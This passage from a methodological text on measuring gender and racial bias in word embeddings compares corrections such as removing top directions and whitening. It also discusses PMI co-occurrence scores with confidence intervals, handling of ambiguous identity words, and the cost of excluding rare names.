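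Mu and Viswanath recommend removing the mean and the top directions from finished embeddings, which takes almost no computing. Their rule of thumb is to remove about one direction for every 100 dimensions. In GloVe, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 46.4 to 52.0 on rare words but lowered it from 77.0 to 74.4 on a set of 65 word pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this on gender bias. They removed one of the top directions from GloVe vectors, then removed the gender direction, and used the resulting vectors in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With the original vectors, the system scored 29.0 points higher on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. Removing the gender direction alone reduced this gap to 19.7 points, or to 10.4 when they also removed it from inherently gendered words. Removing both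 directions reduced the gap to 7.7.

This is good evidence that the method hides gender, but measuring gender is a different goal. The team picked the direction whose removal made male and female words hardest to tell apart, without measuring how closely that direction followed frequency. The direction may therefore contain gender information that a bias score needs.

The most relevant recent test is by Ono and colleagues, who published their correction in August 2026. They object that removing top directions discards information and requires a separate choice for each model. Their alternative, *whitening*, subtracts the mean μ from a vector x and rescales every direction to the same variance:

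z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of a large sample of vectors. They ran ten WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in comparisons of European American and African American names. With the longest name lists, the effect size in GloVe fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

A frequency artefact in the name tests could produce such a drop, but Ono and colleagues didn't measure frequency. They have some evidence that whitening makes cosines more meaningful. In GPT-2, musical instruments scored as less pleasant than weapons before whitening (d = −0.87) and more pleasant afterwards (d = 1.05). Racial associations have no such obvious right answer, so the lower figure for names could also reflect the loss of a real association.

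Whitening also shrinks a frequency direction instead of removing it. In an invented example, the three numbers in each vector represent gender, frequency and other meaning. "He" is (1, 2, 0), "she" is (−1, 1, 0), and a target with no gender component is (0, 2, 1). The target's cosines with "he" and "she" are 0.80 and 0.63, which gives a male lean of 0.17. If the vocabulary has a mean of zero and its standard deviation is four times as large along the frequency direction as along the others, whitening divides the second number by four relative to the rest. The lean falls to 0.09. Removing the frequency direction reduces the lean to zero, but real embeddings rarely separate frequency from gender this cleanly.

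### Counting neighbours instead of training vectors

The mutual-information (PMI) score compares how often a target occurs near each set of seeds, so it has no vectors for frequency to distort. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, showed that it is approximately a log odds ratio:

score ≈ log [(a / a′) / (b / b′)],

where a and b are the target's counts near female and male seeds, and a′ and b′ are the counts of all other words near those seeds. On Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, which means that it was e^1.32 = 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female seed as near a male one. A difference in cosines has no such direct reading.

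The formula also gives a standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b). In the earlier invented example, "nurse" occurred 50 times near female seeds and 60 times near male ones, for a score of 0.92. The standard error is 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.29. In a corpus a tenth of the size, the counts would be 5 and 6 and the score would be the same, but the interval would run from −0.27 to 2.10. Because that interval includes zero, the researcher could not tell whether "nurse" is more associated with the female or the male seeds.

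If a count is zero, the score depends heavily on the small number that the program adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A rare word that never occurs near the female seeds and occurs three times near the male ones would score about −4.6 if the program adds 0.01, as in the shuffling study, and −2.3 if it adds 0.1.

The PMI interval describes chance variation in the co-occurrence counts and treats the seed list as fixed. For embeddings, the usual permutation and bootstrap tests on a single target reshuffle or resample the seed words, so they describe how much the result depends on the seed list. The PMI interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each co-occurrence as independent. One article about a nurse may contribute dozens of co-occurrences, and a sentence with both "she" and "her" can count the same "nurse" twice. Resampling whole documents would give a more realistic interval.

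*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* tests the PMI score on identity words, with good results. Scores from Wikipedia correlated with the percentage of women in each occupation at 0.69 for PMI and 0.70 for both GloVe and SGNS. For first names that both sexes use, the correlations with the percentage of women among their bearers were 0.78 for PMI, 0.74 for GloVe and 0.77 for SGNS. On film and television subtitles, SGNS did better than PMI for occupations (0.79 against 0.66). These correlations measure agreement with outside data, but they don't show whether the levels of the scores are right. The PMI score's slight male skew in shuffled text is a reason for caution about levels.

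The main drawback of PMI is that it misses indirect associations, such as adjectives that a text applies to both nurses and women. PMI and an embedding may even show opposite directions of bias for the same word. In the subtitles, "evil" occurred more often near male words, but its embedding score indicated a female association. The PMI result is easier to trace because a researcher can read the sentences that produced it.

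Word counts can also help check a language model. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares the model's differences between demographic groups with differences in how often each word appears in those groups' clinical notes, which were part of the model's training text. It classifies a model difference as reflecting the notes if the two differences have the same sign, and as contradicting them otherwise. Signs alone are weak evidence, since two unrelated differences would have the same sign about half the time.

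### Scoring only the identity sense

The simplest protection against extra senses is to choose words that nearly always refer to people. A researcher could read 100 sentences per word and keep the words that refer to people in at least 90 of them. If the other senses score 0.25 higher than the identity sense, then having 10% of uses in those senses shifts a linear score by only 0.025. However, when 90 of the 100 sampled sentences refer to people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

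Researchers can also replace an ambiguous word. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues used "african" and "european" as seeds because they are less ambiguous than "black" and "white". But the replacements also differ in meaning from the originals. "African" appears in text about elephants and the politics of a continent, and many Black people in the United States would not call themselves African. The phrase "Black people" is closer in meaning, but a static embedding has a vector for it only if the researcher joins the two words before training. The joined phrase is also rarer than "black", and writers may use it mostly for general statements about the group, so its vector would miss how they describe individuals.

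Researchers can keep the original word by tagging its senses before training. A program labels each "black" as a race or a colour, and training then produces a separate vector for each label. In the earlier invented example, the racial sense scored −0.20 and the blended word −0.025. If 10% of the uses labelled as racial are really about colour, the racial vector scores −0.175, which is still much closer to −0.20 than the blended score. However, the program may rely on stereotypes to assign the labels. If it uses "arrested" as evidence that "black" refers to a person, it will select hostile sentences for the racial vector and exaggerate the bias.

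Zhou and colleagues partly tested the design of scoring each word sense separately when they compared senses of identity words, but they left out personal names. Each sense also occurs less often than the whole word, which can bring frequency effects back.

With a contextual model, a researcher can average the word's vectors over sentences in which it refers to a person. Using the same number of sentences for every word prevents common words from having more precise averages, although it can't undo the effect of frequency during the model's training. Zhou and colleagues always wrote "Japanese people" or "Japanese language" in their test sentences, because a model might not recognize the intended sense without the second word.

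Filtering by sense is easiest with the PMI score, which depends only on occurrences near a seed word. In the "nurse" example, a researcher would have to read at most 110 passages and discard the ones about nursing a drink or a grudge.

### What gets lost when words are excluded

Strict rules on frequency and ambiguity exclude many of the words that bias researchers most need to study. Requiring a single dominant sense would exclude "black" and "white". Requiring at least 5,000 occurrences in Wikipedia would exclude more than half of the Black female names that Wolfe and Caliskan counted, but fewer than half of the white female names. A study using this minimum would cover only the Black women whose names are most familiar to Wikipedia's editors, and the editors may write about those women most favourably.

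The problem is worse for combinations of categories, such as race and gender, because each combination has fewer and rarer words. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) notes that static embeddings still have no standard metric for bias against such combinations.

Pooling rare words is often better than dropping them. Suppose 20 names each have five co-occurrences with one set of seeds and six with the other, as "nurse" did in the smaller corpus. Together they have 100 and 120, which narrows the 95% interval around a score of 0.92 to between 0.65 and 1.18. However, pooling loses the scores of individual names and gives the most common names the most influence. A group label with no synonyms can't be pooled, but reporting its wide interval is more accurate than leaving the group out.
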